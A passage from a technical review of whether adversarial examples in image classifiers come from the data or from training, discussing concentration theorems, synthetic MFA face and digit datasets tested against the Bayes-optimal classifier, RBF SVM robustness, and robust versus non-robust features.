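Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues summarised this work as showing that adversarial examples exist on concentric spheres "even for an optimal classifier". The original paper does not support this. Its bound applies only to classifiers that make errors, and Gilmer and colleagues write that enough data and a suitable network can remove adversarial examples from this dataset. An attacker can change the optimal rule's answer by moving an input 0.15 towards the other sphere, but that distance depends only on the chosen radii, so it is the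 same in two dimensions as in 500.

The bound also explains little about handwritten digits. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contains 1% of MNIST images and lies an average L2 distance of 6.59 from a digit. For a convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the nearest error was only 1.3 away on average. The distribution of the digits would therefore allow errors to be about five times as far away as the trained network's were.

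Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the argument from spheres to all concentrated spaces. In such a space, if a classifier's error region is not too small, small changes can move most inputs into it, whatever the region's shape. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that an attacker does not need unlimited computing time to find such changes. But these results also apply only to classifiers that already make errors.

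### Classes spread over a cube

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, prove a theorem that covers perfect classifiers as well. An image with n pixel values between 0 and 1 is a point in a cube with n dimensions. Let U<sub>c</sub> be the highest density that class c reaches anywhere, where a class spread evenly over the whole cube has density 1. Suppose a classifier assigns label c to at most half of the cube. Then a random member of class c is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within L2 distance ε, with a probability of at least

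1 − U<sub>c</sub> · exp(−πε²)/(2πε)

The published statement has 2π in the exponent, an error that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected using the proof. In the proof, the part of the cube with labels other than c covers at least half of the cube, so all but a tiny volume lies within ε of that part. Only members of class c inside that tiny volume are safe, and their share of the class is at most the volume times U<sub>c</sub>.

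If a class covers the cube evenly, an attack of size 1 succeeds on at least 99.3% of its members. For comparison, two random points in the 3,072-dimensional cube of CIFAR-10 images are about 23 apart. An attack of size 1 can change every pixel value by less than 2% of the brightness range. Under the theorem, any change from the original label is a success, so people would be vulnerable to the same attacks if classes filled the cube.

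The result depends heavily on the assumption that U<sub>c</sub> is not too large. Suppose a class fills a slightly smaller cube, in which every pixel value stays within nine tenths of its range. Over 3,072 values, this raises the density to more than 10¹⁴⁰. The theorem then guarantees nothing for attacks smaller than about 10. An attack of that size, spread evenly, shifts every pixel value by 18% of the range, which anyone would notice.

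Shafahi and colleagues themselves conclude that the distribution of the data matters more than the number of dimensions. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. They prove that the attack size needed to fool every possible classifier then grows by exactly a factor of b, as does the L2 size of the image. The attack stays the same size relative to the image because the classes become just dense enough to cancel the effect of the extra dimensions.

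Ordinary networks nevertheless became much easier to fool on the enlarged digits, which Shafahi and colleagues attribute to weak training. Adversarially trained networks behaved as the theorem predicts, withstanding attacks about twice as large each time the image width doubled.

Shafahi and colleagues also compared digits of 56 × 56 pixels with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have almost the same number of dimensions. The photographs were far easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. The researchers suggest that photographs vary in more ways, which lowers U<sub>c</sub> and makes the theorem's limit stricter. The comparison cannot rule out a simpler explanation, that robust rules for photographs are harder to learn.

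Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, replace the cube with an image generator, a function that smoothly turns d random Gaussian numbers into a picture. If the generator stretches distances by at most a factor L and no class holds more than half of the pictures, a change of size 2L can fool any classifier on more than 80% of them. With suitable scaling, the pictures have an average size of at least √(d − 1), so the change is relatively small when d is large. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if small changes do not fool people, photographs cannot come from a generator that is both very smooth and very high-dimensional.

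They also calculated the limit for a generator with d = 100 trained on CIFAR-10. It implies that a quarter of the pictures can be turned into adversarial examples by changes of at most 10% of their L2 size. Changes of 0.02% were enough to fool an ordinary network on a quarter of the pictures, and changes of 0.2% were enough to fool an adversarially trained one. The limit would allow classifiers 50 times as robust as the better of these two networks, but nobody knows whether such classifiers exist.

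### Harmless noise and harmful attacks

High dimension does explain why random noise is so much less damaging than an attack, a difference Szegedy and colleagues had observed on digits. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) studies two classes that each fill a ball of radius 1. The centres are a short distance 2ε apart, so the balls overlap almost completely, and the classifier's boundary is the plane halfway between the centres.

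Take 10,000 dimensions and ε = 0.05, with each class spread evenly over its ball. The theorems of Sutton and colleagues then give these limits:

| Input | Share misclassified |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | at most 2 in a million |
| After the best attack of size up to 0.1 | all but 2 in a million, or more |
| After random noise of size up to 0.1 | at most 4 in 100,000 |
| After random noise of size up to 1 | at most 5% |

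The overlap looks large but contains almost none of the data, so the classifier is accurate. Along the line joining the centres, a typical point deviates from its own centre by only about 0.01, which leaves it on the correct side of the boundary and about 0.05 away. An attacker crosses that gap by putting the whole change along this line. Random noise spreads over 10,000 directions, so only about a hundredth of its length lies along the line.

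The brittleness in this model comes entirely from the data. Shifting one ball by 0.1 turns it into the other, so each point in one class has a counterpart 0.1 away in the other. By the formula of Pydi and Jog, no classifier can then do better than chance against attacks of size 0.05. A classifier can therefore be nearly perfectly accurate and resistant to noise even on data for which no robust classifier exists.

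Sutton and colleagues found the same contrast between noise and attacks in networks trained to tell two CIFAR-10 classes apart. In the median pair of classes, the network was right on 95.8% of test images, and attacks succeeded on 90%. The team tested each vulnerable image with 2,000 random changes up to five times as large as the successful attack, and only 2.6% of these images were ever misclassified. In one standard network for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, noise up to ten times as large as the attack changed the answer for only 2.5% of vulnerable images. Training with added noise reduced accuracy considerably and barely helped against attacks. These experiments confirm that noise is a poor test of robustness, but they do not show that photographs of different classes lie as close together as the points in the two balls.

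### When a robust classifier can exist

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, asked what data must look like for a robust classifier to exist. Their answer is that at least one class must occupy an exponentially small volume. They call such a class "concentrated", but this is a property of a class and not of the space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues avoid the confusion by using the word "localised". In n dimensions, a class is localised with parameters C, ε and δ if some set S

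- contains at least a share 1 − δ of the class, and
- has a volume of at most C · exp(−nε).

Pal and colleagues scale all inputs to fit inside a ball of radius 1. They prove that if a classifier errs on at most a share δ of inputs under attacks of L2 size ε, at least one class is localised with the same ε and δ. The constant C is the volume of the region that the classifier labels as that class.

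The proof starts from the fact that in at least one class, an attacker can fool the classifier on at most a share δ of the members. The other members must lie at least ε from the boundary of the region with their label. In high dimensions, nearly all of a region's volume is close to its surface. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, removing a layer of thickness ε in n dimensions leaves at most a share (1 − ε)ⁿ of the volume. In 3,072 dimensions, removing a layer of thickness 0.01 leaves at most about 4 parts in 10¹⁴. The members the attacker cannot fool must all lie in what remains.

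This condition is easy to satisfy. Pal and colleagues assume that all data stay at least ε from the edge of the unit ball, which confines them to a fraction (1 − ε)ⁿ of its volume. Every class that meets this assumption is localised if C is the volume of the ball. Localisation does not guarantee robustness, because two classes can occupy the same small set.

Their second theorem therefore requires the classes to be well separated. Each class k needs a set S<sub>k</sub> that contains all but a fraction δ of its members, and at most a fraction γ of its members may lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Some classifier then errs on at most a fraction δ + γ of inputs under attacks of size ε. It gives label k to every point within ε of S<sub>k</sub>, unless the point is also within ε of another class's set. Like the formula of Pydi and Jog, the proof depends only on distances, not on the volumes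 of the sets.

Pal and colleagues use two classes on a sphere to show how data can fall outside the earlier theorems. All members of class 1 lie within 0.1 of the north pole, and class 2 covers the rest of the sphere evenly. A version of the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues for spheres gives no guarantee of adversarial examples here, because the density of class 1 has no upper limit at the pole. In many dimensions, concentration of measure puts nearly all of class 2 near the equator, about 1.5 from class 1, so a boundary midway between them gives a robust classifier with wide margins on both sides.

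The concentric spheres also satisfy both conditions, since they have no volume and are 0.3 apart, yet training still produced networks with errors close to typical inputs. Pal and colleagues suspect that the same is true of photographs. A small change does not turn a picture of a dog into one of a cat, so the classes should be well apart, but their shapes may be so complex that networks learn them only roughly. They add that people sometimes misread a badly written digit and still seem robust to small changes, which the theorems about error regions do not explain. These arguments rely on human judgement rather than measured distances between photographs.

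### Photographs at increasing resolution

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues (2026) measured localisation in three image collections. One shows 15 kinds of vegetable seed and another shows 30 kinds of food. The third contains pictures from ten AI image generators, and the task is to tell which generator made each one. They shrank all the pictures to several resolutions to change the number of dimensions but not the content.

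For each class they computed the smallest box that contains all its pictures, with sides along the directions in which the pictures vary most and least. They measured localisation as λ = −ln(volume)/n. A λ of 0.80 means the box's sides have a geometric mean length of 0.45, and a λ of 2.91 means a length of 0.05.

| Collection | Average λ at 32 × 32 pixels | Average λ at 96 × 96 pixels |
|---|---|---|
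| Seeds | 0.80 | 2.91 |
| Food | 0.82 | 2.27 |
| AI-generated pictures | 1.28 | 2.70 |

With these values, the cube theorem does not show that small changes can fool a network. If a class fits into a box with this volume, its highest density U<sub>c</sub> is at least exp(λn), and the theorem guarantees nothing until the mean squared change per pixel value exceeds roughly λ/π. For a λ of 0.80, that is about 0.25, equivalent to changing a typical pixel value by half the brightness range. The attacks that fooled the team's networks mostly needed a mean squared change between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴.

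The estimates of λ are rough. The seed collection has only 300 pictures per class, which can vary in at most 299 directions, while a colour picture of 96 × 96 pixels has 27,648 dimensions, so a box around the original pictures would have no volume. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore made 100 versions of each picture by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing it, which gave at least 30,000 pictures per class. In most directions, the width of the box reflects these operations rather than the natural variety of seeds. They describe the augmentation as a numerical device, not a faithful sample of each class.

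The rise of λ with resolution is even less certain. At 32 × 32 pixels, 30,000 pictures are about ten times the number of dimensions, but at 96 × 96 they barely exceed it. With so few samples, the narrowest sides of the box are underestimated, which inflates λ. Some real increase is likely, because neighbouring pixels become more alike at higher resolution, but the table does not show how much of the rise comes from each effect.

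These doubts do not change the conclusion about the cube theorem. The smallest λ for any class was 0.66, and the theorem would imply nothing about the measured attacks even if the true value were a few hundred times smaller. Whether the classes are far enough apart for a robust classifier is a separate question. At 96 × 96 pixels, λ was 2.31 for the seed collection as a whole, not far below the 2.91 for single classes. Much of the localisation is therefore a property of the whole collection and does not show that its classes are separate.

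The team also trained 192 networks, combining four architectures (three of them convolutional), four types of defence (including none) and four resolutions from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 for each collection. For each network, they recorded the mean squared change per pixel value that was enough to fool it on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly. For the most robust network at each resolution, this value fell steadily as resolution rose. From the lowest resolution to the highest, it fell about 6-fold for food, 15-fold for seeds and more than 20-fold for AI-generated pictures. Forcing a particular wrong label took, on average, about two to four times the squared change that forcing any wrong label did.

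Whether attacks became easier depends on the measure. A picture of 400 × 400 pixels has 39 times as many values as one of 64 × 64, so the total L2 size of the attacks grew, by a factor of about 1.3 to 2.6. This is well below the 6.25-fold growth expected if the higher resolution had changed only the number of pixels, as with the enlarged digits.

The experiments do not settle whether the brittleness comes from the data or the networks. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) shows that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples, so brittleness does not require training.

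Higher resolution does not force robustness down, because a classifier for large pictures can first shrink them to 64 × 64 by averaging neighbouring pixels and then apply the most robust network for that size. Averaging never increases the mean squared change, so fooling this classifier takes at least as large a change per pixel value as fooling the small network. For seeds, that is about 15 times the squared change that fooled the best network trained on large pictures. The classifier loses some accuracy, because networks for small pictures were usually less accurate. The large-picture networks probably owed part of their extra accuracy to fine detail that is easy to alter, and the experiment does not show whether a different rule could use that detail and remain robust.

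## Synthetic faces and digits: networks tested against a known optimum

The theorems about clouds, spheres and cubes give exact results about the best classifier, but for data that look nothing like photographs. Richardson and Weiss built much more realistic datasets, with images that look like slightly blurred faces and handwritten digits. Each image comes from a known probability model, which lets researchers compare trained networks with the Bayes-optimal classifier.

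### Fifteen datasets in two versions

The synthetic faces are based on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels for attributes such as "smiling", and the digits are based on MNIST. To make a dataset, Richardson and Weiss split the photographs into two classes, such as smiling and not smiling, and fitted a separate MFA, a mixture of thin, flat sheets, to each class. They used gradient descent to adjust the position, directions and thickness of every sheet to make the photographs as probable as possible under the model. The face models had one sheet for every 1,000 photographs, with 10 directions per sheet. The digit models had 25 sheets per class, with 6 directions per sheet.

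Richardson and Weiss then drew training and test pictures from these models for 12 facial attributes, including "male", "eyeglasses" and "heavy makeup", and for three pairs of digits: 0 and 6, 2 and 7, and 4 and 5.

Each dataset has two versions. In the symmetric version, the noise that thickens the sheets has a standard deviation of 0.01 in every pixel and every sheet, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. This approximates the conditions under which the optimal classifier is provably robust. The asymmetric version adds to each class a round cloud of outliers with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every pixel. Its samples look like an average face or digit under heavy static. The centres of the two clouds lie on opposite sides of the average picture, along a direction in which the pictures vary little. Every thin sheet now has a very wide cloud in the opposite class, as the theorem about brittle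 optimal classifiers requires.

### Attacking the optimal classifier

Richardson and Weiss measured how large a change to a picture had to be to alter the classifier's answer, with no limit on its size. They used a simple attack against the optimal classifier, changing the picture in small steps of fixed length. Each step went in the direction that most raised the log density of a component of the other class relative to the picture's own, and the attack ended when the picture crossed the decision boundary.

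They attacked the convolutional networks with the Carlini–Wagner method, a slower and stronger standard attack. It minimises a weighted sum of the L2 size of the change and a penalty that applies until the network's answer changes, and it searches for a good relative weight. When they repeated some of the other experiments with this attack, the changes were similar in size.

The researchers judged whether a change was perceptible by its average L2 size, a histogram of the changes to single pixels, and the pictures themselves. The three checks agreed on all 15 datasets. Imperceptible changes to faces had an average size below 1.5 and altered the vast majority of pixels by at most 5/255. Visible changes had an average size of around 3 and altered many pixels by more than 5/255.

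The outliers made the optimal classifier much easier to fool. The average change that fooled it fell from 3.3 to 0.9 for male and female faces, from 3.1 to 0.8 for smiling, and from 3.0 to 0.5 for the digits 0 and 6.

Pictures in the male/female dataset lie 6.2 on average from the nearest sheet of the opposite class. When all sheets have the same small noise, the optimal boundary runs about halfway to that sheet, so fooling the classifier should take a change of about 3.1. This independently supports the figure of 3.3 and shows that the attack came close to the smallest change possible. The agreement also suggests that the datasets meet the theorem's conditions closely enough, though not exactly. Richardson and Weiss equalised the noise but not the widths of the sheets, and the theorem concerns the limit in which the noise shrinks to zero.

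### Accurate networks with small margins

The networks were plain stacks of convolutional layers with 3 × 3 filters. On the symmetric datasets they classified 98% to 100% of the test pictures correctly, nearly matching the optimal classifier's 100%. Richardson and Weiss also trained two kinds of support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that seeks a boundary with a large margin. The linear SVM can draw only flat boundaries. The RBF SVM can draw curved ones, because it classifies a picture by its weighted similarity to stored training pictures. For five of the symmetric datasets, they give these average L2 sizes for successful attacks:

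| Dataset | Bayes-optimal | Convolutional network | Linear SVM | RBF SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 3.14 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Eyeglasses | 3.89 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.39 |
| Heavy makeup | 3.07 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 2.36 |
| Digits 0 and 6 | 2.98 | 1.84 | 1.09 | 2.69 |
| Digits 4 and 5 | 3.16 | 2.22 | 1.02 | 2.83 |

On the faces, the network's margin is about a quarter of the optimal classifier's. This result is solid because the attack changed the network's answer on every picture, and a better attack could only make the network look more brittle. Since a classifier with wide margins and practically no errors exists for the same data, the brittleness of these networks comes from faulty learning rather than from the data.

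The network comes closer to the optimum on the digits, where its margin is 62% of the optimum for 0 and 6, and 70% for 4 and 5. If an attacker spreads an L2 change of 1.84 evenly over the 784 pixels, each pixel shifts by about 17/255, far more than in the imperceptible attacks on faces. Richardson and Weiss count the networks as vulnerable in all 15 cases, but for the digits it would be more accurate to say that the networks' margins are about a third below the optimum.

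The network was also vulnerable on the toy dataset with noisy copies of two faces, where even a linear classifier could represent the robust solution exactly, so the failure does not require complicated classes.

### More filters, more layers, more pictures

A network might miss the robust solution because it is too small or was trained on too few examples. Richardson and Weiss tested both possibilities on five of the face datasets. They varied the number of filters in the first layer from 4 to 32 and the number of layers from 10 to 20. They also increased the training set to one million pictures, generating new ones at every training step. None of these changes helped significantly, and the margins stayed far below those of the optimal classifier.

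The test with more pictures is the most informative, because Schmidt and colleagues had argued in 2018 that robust classification needs more training examples than ordinary classification. The tests of network design are narrower because all the networks were of the same plain type and kept most of a software library's default settings. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about other architectures or stronger regularisation (extra terms in the loss that favour simple solutions).

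Adversarial training did not find the optimum either. Richardson and Weiss used TRADES, which won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 entries. It adds a penalty, weighted by β, to the ordinary loss when a small attack changes the network's scores. They tried several values of β up to 10. Only one produced a robust network, and that network was considerably less accurate than both the optimal classifier and the RBF SVM.

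The optimal classifier is robust without losing accuracy, so the conflict between accuracy and robustness came from the training method, at least on these datasets. On photographs, one could attribute a similar loss of accuracy to the data.

### Little follow-up

Few researchers have built on this comparison. The university's record of the paper by Richardson and Weiss lists eight Scopus citations, and nobody appears to have repeated the full test of networks against the optimum. A survey, *It Is All About Data* (2023), reports the main result but describes a symmetric dataset as one whose classes have the same variance. The most important condition for the MFA datasets is narrower and concerns only the noise away from the sheets.

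The closest thing to a replication, Javanmard and Mehrabi's *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021), tests only the optimal classifier. They fitted MFA models to the MNIST digits 0 and 6, with 10 sheets per class, and generated 5,000 new digits. They then varied the number of directions in which each sheet extends. For one sample picture in each setting, fooling the optimal classifier took an L2 change of 22.6 with 1 direction, 11 with 10 directions, and 7 with 100. They conclude that the optimal classifier becomes more robust as the sheets occupy fewer of the 784 dimensions.

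These figures are far above the average of 3.0 that Richardson and Weiss measured for the same pair of digits with 6 directions. The models differ in some details, but the attack is probably the main reason. Javanmard and Mehrabi computed each change to fool a separate neural network, then applied it to the optimal classifier. Such a change moves the image toward the network's boundary, which may lie in a very different direction from the optimal classifier's. Two MNIST digits are typically only about 10 apart, so an attacker could replace a 6 with a 0 using a change less than half the size of the largest one in the experiment. The experiment supports the view that the optimal classifier is robust on such data, but it gives only loose upper limits on the margins.

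### Why one support vector machine fails and the other does better

The linear SVM is trained explicitly for a large margin, and it made no errors on the synthetic test pictures, yet its margins were even smaller than the network's. This is probably because the sheets of each class extend in many different directions, and a flat boundary must keep all the sheets of one class on one side and all those of the other class on the other. Few directions in pixel space separate the classes this cleanly, and the classes are close together in those directions. The linear SVM may well find the widest margin that a flat boundary allows, but the optimal classifier's wide margins need a curved boundary.

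The RBF SVM can produce one. It computes

f(x) = Σ<sub>i</sub> α<sub>i</sub> y<sub>i</sub> exp(−γ‖x − x<sub>i</sub>‖²) + b

and gives x the label that matches the sign of f(x). Here x<sub>i</sub> are the training pictures, y<sub>i</sub> are their labels (1 or −1), and training chooses the weights α<sub>i</sub> and the constant b. The parameter γ determines how quickly a training picture's influence fades with distance. If γ is too small, the influence of every picture extends so far that the RBF SVM behaves much like a linear one. Richardson and Weiss chose the highest γ that still gave high accuracy.

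The RBF SVM, trained on the same pictures as the networks, reached 61% to 77% of the optimal margin on the faces in the table and about 90% on the digits. Richardson and Weiss use this result to show that a practical method can learn a robust classifier from a limited number of examples. They also use it to argue against the idea that networks are brittle because they are too linear, since they consider the RBF SVM "probably no less linear" than a network. But they did not measure linearity, and the only completely linear classifier in the experiment was the most brittle.

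### How robust the RBF SVM really is

The RBF SVM was less accurate than the other classifiers. Its accuracy on the 12 synthetic face datasets ranged from 86% to 100%, averaging 95%. It matched the optimal classifier only on "male", "eyeglasses" and the three digit datasets. On the other ten face datasets, no trained classifier matched the optimal classifier's accuracy while also coming close to its margin. The SVM's accuracies on the synthetic faces are all even percentages, as they would be if each dataset had only 50 test pictures, so a difference of a few points means little.

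Richardson and Weiss also average the margins only over successful attacks, which leaves out any picture that withstood the attack. Their accuracy figures show how many did. The accuracy after an attack includes pictures that the network originally got wrong and the attack made right, so the share that withstood the attack is that accuracy minus the original error rate. For "black hair", the network's accuracy is 98% before the attack and 2% afterwards, which means that the attack reversed every answer and no picture withstood it.

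The RBF SVM's accuracy on "bangs" fell from 96% to 18%, so at least 14% of the pictures kept their correct label. This share ranges from 2% to 22% across the face datasets and from 4% to 8% across the digits.

No picture should withstand an attack that may change it by any amount. Su and Li (2022) prove this in *An Efficient Method for Sample Adversarial Perturbations against Nonlinear Support Vector Machines* by noting that the attacker can always replace the picture with a correctly classified training picture from the other class. They searched for small changes by solving a system of equations instead of following the gradient. On a set of 366 MNIST digits, this method fooled an RBF SVM every time. The pictures on which Richardson and Weiss's attack failed were therefore not invulnerable, and the attack probably got stuck.

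Gradient attacks on RBF SVMs are known to get stuck when γ is large. In *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, Han and Rubinstein (2017) trained two SVMs on the same two-dimensional data, one with γ at 100 and the other at 10,000. Both classified every test point correctly. The attack worked against the first, but against the second the points either moved away from the boundary or needed many more steps. With a large γ, the influence of each training example fades quickly with distance, so f(x) is almost constant in the gap between the classes and its gradient is of little use to the attack there. On handwritten digits, Han and Rubinstein found that a small decrease in γ could sharply increase the attack's success rate.

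Richardson and Weiss chose the highest γ that preserved accuracy, which may have both widened the SVM's true margins and obstructed their own attack. The size and direction of the resulting error are unknown. The average could be too low, because the omitted pictures may have had the widest margins, or too high, if the attack also took indirect paths on other pictures.

Some evidence suggests that the margins are wide. As Su and Li raised γ, the smallest changes they found came to resemble the digit itself rather than random patterns. Richardson and Weiss also report that the changes needed to fool the RBF SVM were perceptually meaningful. The uncertainty affects only the claim that existing methods can learn a robust classifier, not the networks' small margins or the existence of a robust optimum.

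### Real faces and photographs of objects

Richardson and Weiss repeated the comparison on real CelebA photographs for five attributes. The trained classifiers ranked as before in robustness. Tiny changes fooled the networks and the linear SVMs, but it took visible changes to fool the RBF SVMs. Averaged over the five attributes, the networks classified 92.5% of the photographs correctly, the RBF SVMs 89.9% and the linear SVMs 88.5%.

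Stalled attacks again affect some of the RBF results. Even after the original errors are subtracted, the attack failed on at least 29% of the photographs for "eyeglasses" and 18% of those for "bangs". For "male" and "smiling" the figure is 1% or less, so leaving out the failures can hardly have distorted those two averages.

The ranking also held for ten pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, such as cats and deer or ships and trucks. The RBF SVM was the most robust, but its accuracy was on average 7 points below the network's. The linear SVM was the most brittle and the least accurate, a further 25 points behind, so low accuracy alone evidently does not make a classifier robust. Without a known optimum, one cannot tell whether the RBF SVM lost those 7 points because robustness on these data requires that loss or because the method is poorly suited to photographs. Richardson and Weiss note that they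 searched only minimally for good settings.

They write that they are "by no means advocating a return to using RBF SVMs". An RBF SVM compares whole pictures pixel by pixel, which works for aligned faces and centred digits but less well for objects that can appear anywhere in a photograph. They hope explicit regularisation will instead give convolutional networks wide margins while keeping the strengths of deep networks.

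Later studies disagree about how robust kernel classifiers, the family that includes RBF SVMs, are. A thesis by Wang (2021), *Adversarial Examples in Simpler Settings*, found that they and neural networks are "non-robust in similar ways". But Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, found that kernel classifiers kept more of their accuracy under attack than ordinary networks did, with an advantage of up to 40 percentage points. They tested both on three datasets of small greyscale images, showing clothes, Japanese characters and digits.

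Yadav and colleagues avoided some of the earlier problems by fixing the size of the attack and counting all test pictures, including those on which the attack failed. They also tried an attack that estimates the gradient by probing the classifier with random changes. It did no better than the ordinary attacks against the standard kernel classifiers, which suggests that misleading gradients were not protecting those classifiers. This reduces the worry about stalled attacks but does not remove it, because probing also reveals little where the scores are nearly constant. The team warns that attacks designed for networks may overestimate the robustness of kernel classifiers.

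Kernel width may explain part of the disagreement with Wang. Yadav and colleagues found that narrower kernels (larger γ) were more robust, and they attribute the robustness of their Gaussian machines to proper tuning. Similarly, Richardson and Weiss observed that an RBF SVM with too wide a kernel is as brittle as a linear one.

The newer results on CIFAR-10 are less favourable to kernels. Kernel classifiers beat fully connected networks in four of five randomly chosen pairs of classes, but by at most 4 points. A small convolutional network, LeNet, was about as robust as the kernel classifiers against L2 attacks and more robust against L∞ attacks. The clear advantage Richardson and Weiss found for kernels on CIFAR-10 may therefore depend on the networks and settings they used.

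Seeking a large margin was not decisive for robustness either. On the Japanese characters, under L∞ attacks of size 40/255, a Gaussian SVM kept 16.2% accuracy and an adversarially trained LeNet kept 28.0%. A classifier with the same type of kernel as the SVM but the logistic loss, a version of the loss that most networks use, kept 73.4%, although it was usually less accurate on unaltered pictures. A classifier that uses a network's usual loss but has a different form can therefore be considerably robust.

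### Whether the outliers rule out a robust classifier

The asymmetric datasets show that an optimal classifier can be brittle on realistic pictures, but not that every accurate classifier must be. The digits allow a calculation that goes beyond what Richardson and Weiss published.

A sample from an outlier cloud typically lies 0.5 × √784 = 14 from the cloud's centre, and almost as far from every sheet of digits. Yet an L2 change of only 0.5 is enough to fool the optimal classifier. The reason is the tiny noise in the sheets. An unaltered digit lies about 0.01 × √784 = 0.28 from its sheet. As it moves away, its density under that sheet falls extremely quickly, and at some distance r the outlier clouds give it a higher density. Leaving out small terms, this happens where

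r²/(2 × 0.01²) = 784 × ln(0.5/0.01)

which gives r ≈ 0.78. A digit therefore has to move only about 0.5 further from its sheet, which matches the measured average. Beyond that point, the label depends on which class's outlier cloud fits better, and the attacker can influence this cheaply because the two centres differ along a direction in which digits vary little.

A different rule gives any picture within 7 of a sheet the label of the nearest sheet, and gives every other picture the label the optimal classifier would. Outliers practically never come within 7 of a sheet, and unaltered digits practically never lie further away, so this rule is almost exactly as accurate as the optimal one. But an attacker now has to change a digit by about 3 to get it relabelled, as in the symmetric version. Outliers may remain easy to relabel, but they look like static rather than recognisable digits.

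A robust classifier that is almost as accurate as the optimal one therefore exists for the asymmetric digits too. The same reasoning applies to the faces, whose outliers lie even further from the sheets because the images have more pixel values. As in the 100-dimensional example with a narrow and a wide Gaussian, the optimal rule is brittle because of how it labels a region with almost no data. Richardson and Weiss trained networks only on the symmetric datasets. If a network trained on the asymmetric ones were brittle, the outliers would not be enough to excuse it.

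### How closely the symmetric datasets resemble photographs

To check their synthetic faces, Richardson and Weiss took networks trained on the symmetric datasets and tested them on real photographs. For "male", accuracy was 88.0%, compared with 92.3% for a network trained on real photographs. For "eyeglasses", it was 91.7%, compared with 98.4%. Across five attributes, accuracy was on average 5 percentage points lower. The synthetic faces evidently contain most of what a network needs to recognise these attributes in real ones.

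However, the synthetic classes are easier to tell apart. A network trained and tested on real photographs recognised smiles with 89.5% accuracy, compared with 100% on the symmetric dataset. Real expressions blend into one another, and people label borderline cases inconsistently. In the synthetic data, the sheets of opposite classes almost never meet, so even similar-looking faces remain separable.

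The test on real photographs also provides little evidence about the noise away from the sheets, which determines whether the optimal classifier is robust. Richardson and Weiss set this noise to 0.01 everywhere to create a dataset with a robust optimum. A network trained on such pictures can recognise real smiles whether or not the noise in real photographs differs between the classes. They acknowledge that real data may contain such asymmetries. Their fitted models originally included a noise estimate for each sheet, but the paper does not report those estimates. Comparing them between smiling and unsmiling faces would be a direct, if rough, test of whether real faces have this asymmetry.

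## Relabelled photographs: patterns that predict well but break easily

Data can make an accurate classifier brittle even when neither class is narrower than the other. This can happen when the label depends on many weak patterns that are reliable together but so faint that a small change to each reverses them all. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed such a distribution in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, and largely the same group later looked for these patterns in photographs.

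### One sturdy feature and 10,000 weak ones

Each input in this distribution is a list of numbers, called features, with a label y that is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature, which is sturdy, equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of the others follows a Gaussian with variance 1 and mean ηy, where η is small.

When η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of 10,000 such features has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so its sign is wrong only if the noise exceeds three standard deviations. The sign therefore predicts the label with 99.87% accuracy. The Bayes-optimal classifier, which also uses the sturdy feature, reaches 99.95%.

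An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can shift the mean of the weak features from 0.03y to −0.03y. This makes them match the weak features of the other class, so their average predicts the correct class only 0.13% of the time. The accuracy of the Bayes-optimal classifier falls to 0.6%. A rule that uses only the sign of the sturdy feature stays 95% accurate, because the attacker would need a change of 1 to affect it.

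Tsipras and colleagues prove that this conflict applies to every classifier. If the sturdy feature matches the label with probability p and a classifier has an error rate of δ on unaltered inputs, the classifier's accuracy under L∞ attacks of size 2η is at most δp/(1 − p). With p = 0.95, the bound is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% accuracy on unaltered inputs is at most 19% accurate under attack.

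The factor of 19 comes from inputs on which the two kinds of feature disagree. On 5% of unaltered inputs, the sturdy feature is wrong and the weak ones usually point to the true label. A classifier must follow the weak features on some of these inputs to exceed 95% accuracy. But an attack can make the weak features usually point to the wrong label on the other 95% of inputs, where the sturdy feature is right. These attacked inputs look the same to the classifier as the original 5% and are 19 times as common.

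If 95% does not count as accurate, no accurate classifier is robust on this distribution, so brittleness is "inherent" in the strongest of the three senses. If the sturdy feature were right 99.9% of the time, a robust rule would be nearly as accurate as the best brittle rule.

Tsipras and colleagues also prove how training affects linear SVMs when the weak features are slightly stronger, with a mean of at least 0.04 in this example. Ordinary training gives more than 99% accuracy, but less than 1% under attack. Adversarial training gives 95% in both cases. Robustness unavoidably lowers accuracy here, so the loss is not a defect of the training method.

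The team looked for the same behaviour in linear classifiers that tell handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold. Ordinary training on the well-correlated pixels alone also produced a robust classifier. As the team added less correlated pixels, accuracy rose and robustness fell.

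### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, extended this distinction to photographs. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels of 1 and −1, a feature is

- useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero;
- robust if that average stays above zero when an attacker chooses the worst permitted change to each image;
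- useful but non-robust if it is useful and the attacker can push the average below zero.

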